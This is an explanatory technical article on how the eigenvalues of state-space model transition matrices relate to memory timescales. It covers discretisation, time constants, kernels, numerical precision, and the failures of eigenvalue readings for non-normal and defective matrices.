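# Reading memory timescales from the eigenvalues of state-space models

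## What is a linear recurrence, and how do state-space models use it?

In deep learning, a state-space model is a neural network layer for sequences such as text, audio or sensor readings. It processes the sequence one element at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, which holds everything the layer retains of earlier elements. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, instead use attention layers, which store every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and compare the current token with all of them. The computation attention requires therefore grows with the square of the sequence length, while that of a state-space layer grows in proportion to the length. However, a state-space layer must compress what it retains into its fixed-length state, and Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that this compressed state limits how effective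 a recurrent model can be.

One matrix multiplies the state at every step and determines how long a trace of each sequence element remains in the state. The eigenvalues of this matrix set how fast each component of the past fades, so researchers read them as memory timescales. This reading is sometimes exact and sometimes badly wrong.

### The recurrence

The layer computes two lines at each step t:

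h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input, h_t is the hidden state, and y_t is the output. The transition matrix A carries the previous state forward, B maps the input into the state, and C maps the state to the output.

Suppose the state is one-dimensional and starts at zero, with A = 0.9, B = C = 1, and inputs 2, 0, 1. The successive states are h_1 = 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2, h_2 = 0.9 × 2 + 0 = 1.8, and h_3 = 0.9 × 1.8 + 1 = 2.62. The last state equals 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 1 × 1, where each input is weighted by 0.9 raised to the number of steps since it arrived. A single input of 1 followed by zeros would produce the outputs 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. This sequence is the layer's kernel, and its value after k steps is C A^k B.

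The recurrence is linear because no nonlinear function is applied to the state between steps. Classical recurrent networks apply one, usually tanh, and theorists long considered it one reason those networks worked. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, removed it from an otherwise unchanged deep network, and accuracy on ListOps, a long-sequence reasoning task, rose from 43.9% to 50.4%. Their explanation is that the nonlinear layers between the recurrences supply the missing expressive power. Linearity also makes training fast, since a computer can process all the steps of a linear recurrence in parallel.

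### Eigenvalues and modes

When the state has more than one dimension, A mixes its entries, so no single entry has its own decay rate. Writing the state in terms of A's eigenvectors undoes the mixing, because an eigenvector is a direction that A only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ.

Suppose the matrix A has rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. The state (1, 0) is half the first eigenvector plus half the second. After three steps without input, the (1, 1) component has shrunk to 0.9³ = 0.729 of its original size and the (1, −1) component to 0.5³ = 0.125, so the state is (0.427, 0.302). Each component decays as a simple exponential, but the entries of the state do not because each one mixes the two components.

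In general one writes A = P Λ P⁻¹, where the columns of P are the eigenvectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. In the new coordinates z = P⁻¹h, component j obeys

z_(j,t) = λ_j z_(j,t-1) + (its share of the input)

and has nothing to do with the other components. Each such component is a mode, and the set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. The kernel becomes a weighted sum of the powers λ_j^k, with weights that depend on how strongly B writes to each mode and C reads from it.

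The eigenvalues of A can be complex even when every entry of A is real. A complex eigenvalue has a magnitude r and an angle θ, called its phase. At each step the mode scales by r and rotates by θ, so when r is below one, its contribution to the kernel is a decaying oscillation whose rate of decay depends only on r. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below one, old inputs fade and the state stays bounded, but a mode with a magnitude above one grows without limit.

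Orvieto and colleagues note that an arbitrarily small change to its entries can make any matrix diagonalisable, but computing the diagonal form may still be impractical. In *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) worked out P for their model's starting matrix and found entries as large as 2^(4N/3) for a state of N dimensions. At N = 64 that exceeds 10^25, and ordinary computer arithmetic can't carry out the change of coordinates.

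### From a rate to a factor per token

Many state-space models begin from a continuous-time equation, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), a form they inherit from control theory. In this version the eigenvalues of A are rates. A mode with rate a and no input evolves as e^(at), which decays when a is negative. To apply the equation to tokens, one treats them as samples taken at intervals of Δ, the step size. Between two tokens the mode then changes by the factor

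λ = exp(aΔ)

so the rate and the step size jointly determine the decay per token. With a = −0.5 and Δ = 0.1 the factor is 0.951, and less than 1% of the mode remains after 100 tokens. With the same a and Δ = 0.001 the factor is 0.9995, and 95% remains. Those two step sizes are the ends of the range from which Gu and Dao drew Mamba's initial values. The rate of −0.5 is realistic too: two common starting schemes, S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv, give every mode a real part of −1/2 and vary only the imaginary parts, which set the oscillation. At the start of training, then, Δ alone separates slow layers from fast ones. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) stresses the same dependence of the discretised eigenvalues on Δ.

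The formula exp(aΔ) comes from zero-order hold, a conversion rule that is exact if the input stays constant between samples. The bilinear rule instead gives (1 + aΔ/2)/(1 − aΔ/2). For a = −0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the two agree to four decimal places. At aΔ = −4, zero-order hold gives 0.018, while the bilinear rule gives −0.333, a mode that fades more slowly and flips its sign at every token. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, found little difference in accuracy between the rules, but anyone who computes timescales from published weights has to know which one the model uses. Sign conventions also vary. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, write the factor as exp(−AΔ) with positive A, which is equivalent.

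### The model families

S4, the model of Gu, Goel and Ré, takes its initial A from a theory called HiPPO, which gives matrices that let the state summarise the whole input history. In an earlier model, replacing a random matrix with a HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on handwritten digits, presented pixel by pixel, from 60% to 98%. S4 reduced the computation these matrices require by splitting them into a part with orthogonal eigenvectors and a small correction. S4D, the diagonal version from Gu, Gupta and colleagues, drops the correction and performs about as well. It consists of separate one-dimensional recurrences, so its eigenvalues can be read directly from its parameters and Δ.

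The Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) of Orvieto and colleagues does not use continuous time. It learns the magnitude and phase of each eigenvalue directly, with a parameterization that always keeps the magnitude below one. It also scales down the input to slow modes, which would otherwise accumulate very large values.

S4, S4D and the LRU have a fixed recurrence, in which the transition matrix is the same at every step. Such a layer applies the same decay after a filler word as after a name it will need later. Gu and Dao showed this weakness with Selective Copying, a task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. An S4 layer scored 18.3%, and letting the current token determine Δ, B and C raised the score to 97.0%. This change defines Mamba and produces a gated recurrence, one whose transition matrix depends on the input. The underlying A remains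 a learned constant, so the decay varies only through Δ.

The word "gated" comes from older recurrent networks, and the simplest case shows the link. Let the state have one dimension with a = −1, and let Δ = log(1 + e^z), where z is a linear function of the current token. Then exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^z). Writing g_t for one minus this factor, the update becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

A large Δ pushes g_t towards one and overwrites the state; a small Δ leaves the state nearly intact and ignores the token.

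Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced as a refinement of Mamba with a core layer two to eight times faster, simplifies the transition further. As *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) describes it, the matrix is the identity times a single number α_t, so everything in a given state decays at the same rate. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, object that such a layer cannot discard one stored association without weakening all the others. Their Gated DeltaNet has a matrix S as its state, which links keys to values (a name to a phone number, say), and updates it by

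S_t = S_(t-1) α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where k_t and v_t are the current key and value, and β_t, between zero and one, sets how strongly the new value replaces the old. Since the layer scales keys to length one, the state shrinks by α_t(1 − β_t) along the current key and by α_t in every other direction.

| Model | Eigenvalues of the transition at one token | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
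| S4 | (1 + a_jΔ/2)/(1 − a_jΔ/2) | fixed |
| S4D | exp(a_jΔ), or the bilinear form | fixed |
| LRU | learned directly, magnitude below one | fixed |
| Mamba | exp(a_jΔ_t) | gated |
| Mamba-2 | α_t, the same for the whole state | gated |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t(1 − β_t) along the key, α_t elsewhere | gated |

Mamba uses real eigenvalues by default because Gu and Dao found that they worked well on all but one of their tasks. *Mamba-3* (March 2026) brings back complex eigenvalues and reports gains in expressive power.

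Language models have mostly moved to the gated designs, and many combine them with attention. Yang and colleagues describe interleaving the two kinds of layer as common practice and cite the language model MiniMax-01 as an example. *Mamba-3* reports results both for its layers alone and for interleaved hybrids. Designers add attention to improve retrieval. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on identical data and tested them on six real-world retrieval tasks. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, a Transformer 37.0%, and a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and attention 40.1%. The hybrid's attention layers had a window of 2,000 tokens, and the test inputs were no longer than that, so attention could reach every token directly. The decay rates of a hybrid's recurrent layers therefore do not cap what the whole model can retrieve.

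### A whole block

The recurrence is one part of a block, which a model repeats many times. In Gated DeltaNet, learned projections first turn each token's vector into keys, values and queries (queries are used for reading, as C is above). A short convolution, which is a small filter, then blends each of these with its counterparts from the last few tokens. The recurrence runs next. An output gate multiplies its normalised result, entry by entry, by numbers computed from the current token, and a last projection restores the original width. Finally, a residual connection adds the block's input to its output. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes much the same order for Mamba-2: local memory, state update, gating, projection. The LRU's block has no short convolution.

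Two of these parts let information bypass the recurrence. The short convolution supplies the last few tokens even if the state decays immediately, and the residual connection passes the current token along unchanged. The output gate, unlike a gated recurrence, acts on one position at a time and doesn't change how long the state lasts. The two effects can be separated on the Selective Copying task, where putting the S4 layer into Mamba's block, output gate included, raised its score from 18.3% to 56.4%, and making the recurrence itself depend on the input raised it to 99.8%.

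### The tests

Work on these models often uses three tests. Long Range Arena is a set of tasks that require reasoning over long sequences. Its hardest task, Path-X, has sequences of 16,384 steps, and no model before S4 could solve it. In multi-query associative recall, the model receives a list of key–value pairs and must then return the values for several of the keys. In passkey retrieval, the model must return a short code hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text.

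### Eigenvalues near one

The link between eigenvalues and memory is much older than state-space models. Training a recurrent network involves passing an error signal backwards through the steps. In a linear recurrence, each step back multiplies the signal by the transpose of A, which has the same eigenvalues as A. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2016) credits Hochreiter (1991) with identifying these vanishing and exploding gradients, and Bengio et al. (1994) with showing that they necessarily arise when a network learns to store information reliably.

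Their remedy was to force the transition matrix to be unitary, so that it preserves the length of every vector and all its eigenvalues have magnitude exactly one. They tested it on a task in which a network must reproduce ten symbols after a long run of blanks. The unitary network solved the task at delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps, whereas an LSTM, the standard gated network of the time, beat a memoryless strategy only at 100. Their proof rules out exploding gradients but not vanishing ones, because the network kept a nonlinearity between steps. In a purely linear recurrence, a unitary matrix prevents both.

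*Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (Henaff, Szlam and LeCun, 2016) then showed by construction that an eigenvalue's angle matters as well as its magnitude. The paper gives explicit linear-transition solutions to two memory tasks, both with every eigenvalue at magnitude one. For copying, the modes rotate at many different speeds and realign exactly when the output is due. For adding two marked numbers in a long sequence, the modes don't rotate, and the state holds a running sum. Networks that started from random rotations learned to copy easily but struggled to add, and networks that started from the identity matrix did the reverse.

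Orvieto and colleagues found the same division seven years later. They agree that long-range tasks need eigenvalue magnitudes close to one, since otherwise the signal from distant tokens dies out. But on Path-X, an LRU with such magnitudes and with initial phases spread around the whole circle performed at chance on the test set. Restricting the initial phases to a narrow band near zero raised test accuracy to 94.2%.

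## How is an eigenvalue converted into a memory timescale?

A mode that receives no new input shrinks by the factor |λ| at every step, so |λ|^k of it remains after k steps. The time constant τ is the number of steps after which 1/e of the mode is left, about 37%. Setting |λ|^τ = 1/e and taking logarithms gives

τ = −1/ln|λ|

The half-life follows in the same way from a remaining share of one half:

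half-life = ln(0.5)/ln|λ| ≈ 0.69 τ

Both formulas need a magnitude between zero and one. At exactly one the mode never fades and τ is infinite.

| Magnitude of λ | τ (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 43.7 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 69.0 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 693 | 4,603 |

The common shortcut 1/(1 − |λ|) works well when |λ| is near one, where it overestimates the timescale by half a step. It is poor for modes that decay quickly, giving 2 steps instead of 1.4 at |λ| = 0.5.

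Part of a stored value remains after one time constant, τ. In *Naju*, a preprint on a gated layer, Lim and Yoon (2026) give the example of an eigenvalue of 0.999, for which 36.8% of the value remains after 1,000 steps and 13.5% after 2,000. The length of the memory therefore depends on the smallest remaining fraction that one counts. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) defines an effective memory horizon as the lag beyond which every contribution is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. For a mode that starts at size one, the horizon is τ ln(1/ε), which is 4.6τ at a tolerance of 1% and 6.9τ at 0.1%.

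A desired memory timescale can also be converted into an eigenvalue magnitude. To keep a fraction ρ of a value for L steps, a mode needs an eigenvalue with magnitude at least ρ^(1/L). Keeping half of the value for 10,000 steps requires a magnitude of about 0.99993.

### Oscillation and step size

A complex eigenvalue has a second timescale. Its magnitude sets τ as before, and its angle turns the mode through a full circle every

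2π/|arg λ| steps

where arg λ is the angle in radians, between −π and π. A mode with magnitude 0.99 and angle 0.1 has a time constant of 99.5 steps and a period of 63. A negative real eigenvalue has an angle of π, so it flips sign at every step and has a period of two.

In a layer with real outputs, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs. Each pair adds a term proportional to r^k cos(θk + φ) to the kernel, where k is the lag, r and θ are the eigenvalue's magnitude and angle, and φ is a fixed offset. This term crosses zero twice in every period, and at those lags the pair contributes nothing to the output even though the state still holds information about the input. The envelope r^k shows how the mode's memory decays, which a kernel value at a single lag can miss.

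Under zero-order hold, where λ = exp(aΔ), the time constant becomes

τ = 1/(|Re a|Δ) tokens

*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same correspondence between the discrete and continuous forms. With S4D's default real part of −1/2, τ is 2/Δ. Gu and colleagues draw Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, so an S4D layer starts training with time constants between 20 and 2,000 tokens.

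The S4D-Lin scheme sets the rates to a_n = −1/2 + iπn, so mode n has a period of 2/(nΔ) tokens and every mode has completed a whole number of cycles at lag 2/Δ. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* uses this to show that a kernel with equal weights has a spike at that lag. The proof leaves out the decay, which reduces the spike to 37% of its undamped height with the default real part. At Δ = 0.01 the spike is 200 tokens back, and a list of time constants would not reveal it.

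The continuous-time formula fails under the bilinear rule when a mode oscillates fast. In an S4D-Lin layer with 64 state dimensions and Δ = 0.1, the fastest mode has the rate −0.5 + 31πi. Its time constant is 20 tokens under zero-order hold but 494 under the bilinear rule, which lengthens τ by a factor of about 1 + (Im(a)Δ/2)². This matters in practice because the example code that Gu and colleagues publish for S4D-Lin uses the bilinear rule. A period computed from Im(a)Δ can also be wrong. Zero-order hold turns this mode by 3.1π per token, which is indistinguishable from 0.9π in the opposite direction, so the true period is 2.2 tokens rather than 0.65. Computing the time constant and period from the magnitude and angle of λ avoids both errors.

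### The kernel as a sum of modes

A time constant describes one mode, whereas the kernel combines all of them:

K(k) = Σ c_i b_i λ_i^k

The weight of mode i is the product of its input coefficient b_i and its output coefficient c_i. A mode with zero weight contributes nothing to the output, however slowly it decays.

Suppose a layer has one fast mode with λ = 0.9 and weight 1, and one slow mode with λ = 0.999 and weight 0.001. The slowest eigenvalue implies a time constant of about 1,000 steps, with 1% of an input remaining after 4,600. The layer's actual kernel, 0.9^k + 0.001 × 0.999^k, drops below 1/e of its initial value after 10 steps and below 1% after 45. The slow mode's contribution exceeds the fast mode's from step 67, when the kernel is at 0.2% of its initial value.

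| | Fast mode | Slow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.001 |
| Time constant (steps) | 9.5 | 999.5 |
| Sum of its kernel over all lags | 10 | 1 |
| Sum of its squared kernel | 5.3 | 0.0005 |

Whether the slow mode is negligible depends on the input. If the input is constant, the contributions from all lags add up, and the slow mode supplies one eleventh of the output. If the inputs are random and independent, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical size of the output depends on the squared kernel. By that measure, the slow mode is about ten thousand times weaker than the fast one.

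Methods for compressing these models differ in which measure they use. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023), which converts long convolutions into compact recurrences, ranks modes by the summed size of their contribution, |c_i b_i|/(1 − |λ_i|), and discards the lowest. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) ranks them by the energy of their impulse response, which is |c_i b_i|²/(1 − |λ_i|²) for a model with one input and one output. In the example, a threshold at 1% of the largest score would keep the slow mode under the first ranking and remove it under the second.

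Neither score accounts for cancellation between modes. With weights of 1 and −1 on the eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.98, the kernel starts at zero, rises to about 0.25 at lag 69 and then decays. Such opposing weights can be very large in layers with a non-normal transition matrix, so the scores are only a guide to the kernel.

### How exponentials build a power law

A power law k^(−α) shrinks by the same factor each time the lag doubles, whereas an exponential shrinks by the same factor each time a fixed number of steps passes. No finite set of decaying exponentials can follow a power law forever, because beyond the slowest time constant the sum itself decays exponentially. Over a limited range, however, a few are enough. The reason is the identity

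k^(−α) = (1/Γ(α)) ∫₀^∞ s^(α−1) e^(−sk) ds

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is a constant once α is fixed. The right-hand side is a mixture of exponentials with every possible rate s. Replacing the integral with a sum over rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale leaves a finite bank of modes, with time constants in geometric progression and positive weights.

*Thermodynamic bounds for diffusion in non-equilibrium systems with multiple timescales* (2022) compares t^(−3/2) with a sum of six exponentials, whose time constants τ run from 0.01 to 1,000 in factors of ten and whose weights are τ^(−3/2). The paper compares the two only visually, so the ratios given here were calculated separately. Between t = 10 and t = 1,000, the sum stays between 0.29 and 0.47 times the power law, so multiplying it by a single constant brings it within about 25% of the power law over that range. At t = 5,000,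 past the longest time constant, the original ratio has dropped to 0.08. In finance, where power-law averages take a lot of computation, Bochud, in *Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials*, cites volatility models that approximate them with 5 and 12 exponentials.

*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that the number of modes needed for forecasting with a power-law kernel (α above one) grows as the square of log(1/error). Reducing the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about four times as many modes. One factor of the logarithm comes from the range of timescales the modes must span, and the other from how densely they must fill it. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for any linear recurrence, diagonal or not, so choosing a different transition matrix can't improve the scaling. It doesn't specify the constants, so the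 result can't be used to choose between 16 modes and 64.

In their preprint *Fractional State Space Transition for Long Sequence Modeling*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2026) build such a bank into a gated layer called FRAC. They prove that geometrically spaced time constants can approximate their target kernel, whose tail follows a power law, to any accuracy over any finite horizon. In one test, they trained small single-layer models on sequences of 512 tokens and evaluated them on sequences of up to 128,000. All the models deteriorated as the sequences grew, but FRAC deteriorated least. The models had to accumulate events with a power-law decay, the kernel FRAC is designed to approximate, so the test is more a check on the construction than evidence about language.

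No single time constant describes the memory of a layer like this. A kernel of 1/k takes 10 steps to halve from lag 10 and 1,000 steps from lag 1,000.

### Persistence and recovery

A long time constant means that a trace of an input persists in the state, but this doesn't guarantee that the input can be recovered, since the same state holds traces of all the other inputs too. The memory function M(k) measures how well the input from k steps ago can be recovered. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, define it by driving a layer with random inputs and fitting the best linear readout for that earlier input. M(k) is the share of the input's variance that the readout recovers. The sum of M(k) over all delays cannot exceed N, the number of state dimensions.

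For a linear recurrence M(k) follows from the eigenvalues alone:

M(k) = v_kᵀ (V Vᵀ)⁻¹ v_k

Here v_k is the vector of the powers λ_1^k, …, λ_N^k, and the columns of V are these vectors for all delays. With a single real mode, this reduces to (1 − λ²)λ^(2k), which sums to one over all delays. The readout can recover 19% of the current input from a mode at 0.9, but only 0.2% from a mode at 0.999, along with 0.03% of the input from 1,000 steps ago. The slow mode has the same total capacity as the fast one but spreads it over thousands of delays.

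Guan and colleagues calculated the memory function for several sets of 32 eigenvalues. S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin gave longer and stronger memory than random or evenly spaced values. They also conclude that S4 and S4D are theoretically equivalent because only the eigenvalues enter the formula, but this assumes an ideal readout, which training doesn't always produce. Gu and colleagues tested a diagonal layer with exactly the same eigenvalues as S4's original matrix. Its accuracy was 5.5 points below S4D-Inv on images presented pixel by pixel and 10.2 points below on speech, although S4 itself scored slightly above S4D-Inv on both. The diagonal layer probably did worse because the ideal readout for closely similar exponentials needs large, finely balanced coefficients, which are hard to reach by gradient descent.

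### Reading a trained S4D layer

For each channel of the layer, the example code of Gu and colleagues stores the logarithm of Δ, the logarithm of −Re(a), the imaginary part of a, and the coefficients b and c. The timescales can be calculated from these values in five steps.

1. Recover the rates and the step size. Exponentiate the logarithms and restore the minus sign on the real part. Each channel has its own recurrence, and the arrays hold only one member of each conjugate pair.
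2. Discretise: compute λ from a and Δ with the conversion rule the model used in training. The input coefficient changes too, to b̄ = b(λ − 1)/a under zero-order hold and to b̄ = Δb/(1 − aΔ/2) under the bilinear rule.
3. Compute τ = −1/ln|λ| and the period 2π/|arg λ| for every mode.
4. Multiply c by b̄ to get each weight w, and score the modes by |w|/(1 − |λ|) or by |w|²/(1 − |λ|²).
5. Compute the kernel, K(k) = 2 Re Σ w λ^k, over the full sequence length, and find the lag by which the running sum of K² reaches, say, 99% of its total. If that lag is far below the slowest time constant, the slow modes have little weight or cancel one another.

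Using the stored b in place of b̄ is an easy mistake in step 4. For small step sizes, b̄ is close to Δb, so with equal stored coefficients, inputs enter a mode with Δ = 0.001 at about a hundredth of the strength with which they enter a mode with Δ = 0.1. Lim and Yoon call this coupling a drawback of continuous-time designs, because shrinking Δ to retain more also writes new inputs more weakly unless other parameters compensate. In Mamba, Δ changes from token to token, so the same steps give the time constants for only one value of Δ.

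*Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the kernels directly. The researchers trained single-layer S4D models to detect security vulnerabilities in source code, with inputs of up to 256 tokens, then extracted their kernels. The plain S4D model's kernel was strongest at 0.18 cycles per token, or one oscillation every five to six tokens. When the model combined convolution outputs with the original embeddings before the S4D layer, the strongest frequency fell to about 0.02, or one oscillation every 50 tokens, and the F1 score rose from 87.0 to 88.0. The researchers conclude that the plain layer learns only short-range dependencies.

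The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because a frequency gives a mode's period, not its decay rate. A mode that oscillates every six tokens can have a time constant of 500 tokens. The time-domain measures, peak height and transition sharpness, don't capture decay either. Applying steps 3 and 5 to the same trained weights would settle whether the conclusion holds.

### Plotting and precision

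Papers often display a spectrum as a histogram of |λ| or as points inside the unit circle. Both compress long memories into a narrow region near |λ| = 1. The magnitudes 0.999 and 0.9995 look identical on such a plot, yet their time constants are 999.5 and 1,999.5 steps. In a histogram with 50 equal bars between zero and one, the last bar starts at 0.98 and contains every time constant above 49.5 steps, so it groups time constants of 50 and 50,000 steps together.

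A histogram of log τ avoids this because equal distances on its axis represent equal ratios of memory length. For example, Gu and colleagues draw S4D's initial Δ values uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so under zero-order hold the time constants are spread evenly between 20 and 2,000 tokens on the log τ axis. In a histogram of magnitude, about 80% of the same modes fall in the last of the 50 bars and the rest in the two bars before it. Weighting each mode by its score from step 4 also prevents modes that contribute little to the output from dominating the histogram.

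Rounding an eigenvalue near one can also change its time constant substantially. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, values just below one are about 0.004 apart. The largest value below one is 0.9961, with a time constant of 255 steps, and the next is 0.9922, with 127. An eigenvalue of 0.999 rounds to exactly one, which turns a memory of 1,000 steps into one that never fades. Float32 values just below one are about 0.00000006 apart, so the format can represent time constants of millions of steps.

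Implementations therefore usually store decays as logarithms and compute with them in higher precision. A floating-point number keeps roughly the same relative accuracy at any size, so even bfloat16 can hold a log-decay of −0.001 to within 0.2%, and the time constant is equally accurate. The S4D model in *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026) stores the logarithms of both the decay rates and the step size. It also keeps the powers of λ in float32, because the graphics processor's faster TF32 format would otherwise corrupt the slow modes. TF32 values just below one are about 0.0005 apart, so the longest finite time constant an eigenvalue can have in that format is about 2,000 steps. Anyone who extracts a spectrum from published weights should likewise convert the stored parameters to float32 or float64 before exponentiating.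 Under zero-order hold, they should take τ directly from Re(a)Δ without forming λ.

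## When do the eigenvalues of a fixed recurrence misstate its memory?

The eigenvalue reading fails completely for a shift register, such as a row of 64 cells. At every step, each cell passes its number to the next, the first cell takes the new input, and the number in the last cell is discarded. The transition matrix has ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Because the matrix is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are all zero. This corresponds to a time constant of zero steps, even though the state holds the last 64 inputs exactly.

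This device is also called a delay line, and it need not look like a chain. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (White, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2004) replaces the cells with any N mutually orthogonal directions, and each step moves the content of one direction to the next. The resulting matrix can have non-zero entries throughout, but it still satisfies A^N = 0, so every input vanishes after N steps, which is all we can infer from the zero eigenvalues.

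An arbitrarily small change can make any matrix diagonalisable, but the eigenvalues can still misstate its memory. Suppose the last cell feeds back into the first with a weight of one millionth. The eigenvalues are now the 64 solutions of λ^64 = 10⁻⁶, which lie on a circle of radius 0.81 and have a time constant of 4.6 steps. The register works as before, except that each input reappears after 64 steps at a millionth of its size. With a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, the radius is 0.56. A change far too small to matter for the stored inputs therefore moves every eigenvalue, and none of these values indicates that the register holds inputs for 64 steps.

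### Non-normal matrices

*Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2019) defines a normal matrix as one with a set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. For a real matrix A, this is equivalent to AAᵀ = AᵀA. For a normal recurrence matrix, the squared length of the state is the sum of the squared sizes of its modes, so if every mode shrinks, the state shrinks too, and the largest eigenvalue magnitude limits how slowly it can shrink.

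The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix can be almost parallel, so a short vector can be the difference between two long ones. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8) has eigenvectors (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (10, −1), with eigenvalue 0.8. The state (0, 1) equals 10(1, 0) − (10, −1), where both terms have length about ten and nearly cancel. They shrink at different rates, so they soon stop cancelling. After six steps, this transient growth has brought the state to (2.69, 0.26), almost three times its original length, even though both modes shrink at every step.

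Every matrix can also be written in a triangular form, called the Schur form, using orthogonal coordinates. The eigenvalues are on the diagonal. The entries on one side of the diagonal are one-way connections that pass activity from one direction to the next and never back, as in the delay line. The spectrum doesn't include these entries, which are all zero exactly when the matrix is normal. *Regimes and mechanisms of transient amplification in abstract and biological neural networks* (Christodoulou, Vogels and Agnes, 2022) uses this form to vary the eigenvalues and the one-way connections independently, and obtains many different patterns of transient growth.

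Neuroscientists studied one-way connections as a form of memory before state-space models existed. In *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, Goldman (2009) showed that a network can keep activity going after a stimulus ends by passing it along a chain of states. Many had assumed that this required positive feedback, which in a linear network means an eigenvalue near one. Goldman also showed that some recurrent networks work this way despite their feedback connections, and tuned such networks to integrate their inputs. The shift register has no slow modes, but it can also add up its recent inputs. If its output is the sum of all 64 cells, the kernel stays at one for 64 steps and then drops to zero.

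### What transient growth gains under noise

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, worked out how much a non-normal matrix can gain. They add independent random noise to every state dimension at every step. For the input from k steps ago, they then compute the Fisher information J(k), which measures how precisely one could estimate that input from the current state if one knew all the others:

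J(k) = bᵀ(Aᵀ)^k S⁻¹ A^k b, where S = Σ A^j (A^j)ᵀ

Here b is a unit-length input vector, and S is the covariance of the noise that accumulates when each step adds noise of variance one. The sum of J(k) over all lags is exactly 1 for every stable normal matrix, regardless of size, and at most N for any N-by-N matrix.

In the shift register an input keeps its full size, but by lag k its cell holds noise from k + 1 steps, so J(k) = 1/(k + 1). Over 64 lags this adds up to 4.7, nearly five times the limit for normal matrices. A total closer to 64 requires amplification. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) gives J(k) = α^k(α − 1)/(α^(k+1) − 1) for a chain whose cells amplify what they pass on, where α is the squared gain per cell. At α = 2 the total is 32.8, but an input reaches the last cell at three billion times its original size, which is too large for any practical layer.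 Ganguli and colleagues also show that saturating nonlinearities lower the limit from N to √N.

Memory also depends on where the input enters. If it enters the register at the last cell, it is gone one step later and the total is 1/64. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves that the average total over all input directions is always one, at any horizon. Non-normality redistributes the memory without raising this average. In one family of 32-dimensional matrices, built by distorting a rotation by a factor of up to ten, the best direction had a typical total of 4.3 and the worst 0.045. Determining how well a layer remembers its input therefore requires B as well as the full matrix A.

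There is some evidence that trained networks benefit from non-normal starting matrices. Orhan and Pitkow started small recurrent networks from chains, identity matrices or random rotations and trained them to copy ten symbols across a sequence of 500 steps. Only 46 of the 462 runs that started from a simple chain brought the loss below half that of a random baseline, but none of the runs with normal starting matrices did. These networks had a nonlinearity between steps, so the result doesn't transfer directly to state-space layers.

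### Repeated eigenvalues

The shift register is an extreme case of a defective matrix, which has too few eigenvectors to be diagonalised. The standard form of such a matrix consists of Jordan blocks, each with one eigenvalue repeated along the diagonal and ones directly above it. A block of size two with eigenvalue 0.9 has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). After k steps, the diagonal entries are 0.9^k, as for an ordinary mode, but the top-right entry is k × 0.9^(k−1).

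| Steps | Ordinary mode, 0.9^k | Corner entry, k × 0.9^(k−1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 3.87 | 11 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 1.41 | 33 |
| 50 | 0.0052 | 0.29 | 56 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.0030 | 111 |

The corner entry peaks at both steps 9 and 10 and doesn't drop to 1/e of that peak until step 30. An ordinary mode at 0.9 takes ten steps to drop to 1/e of its starting value.

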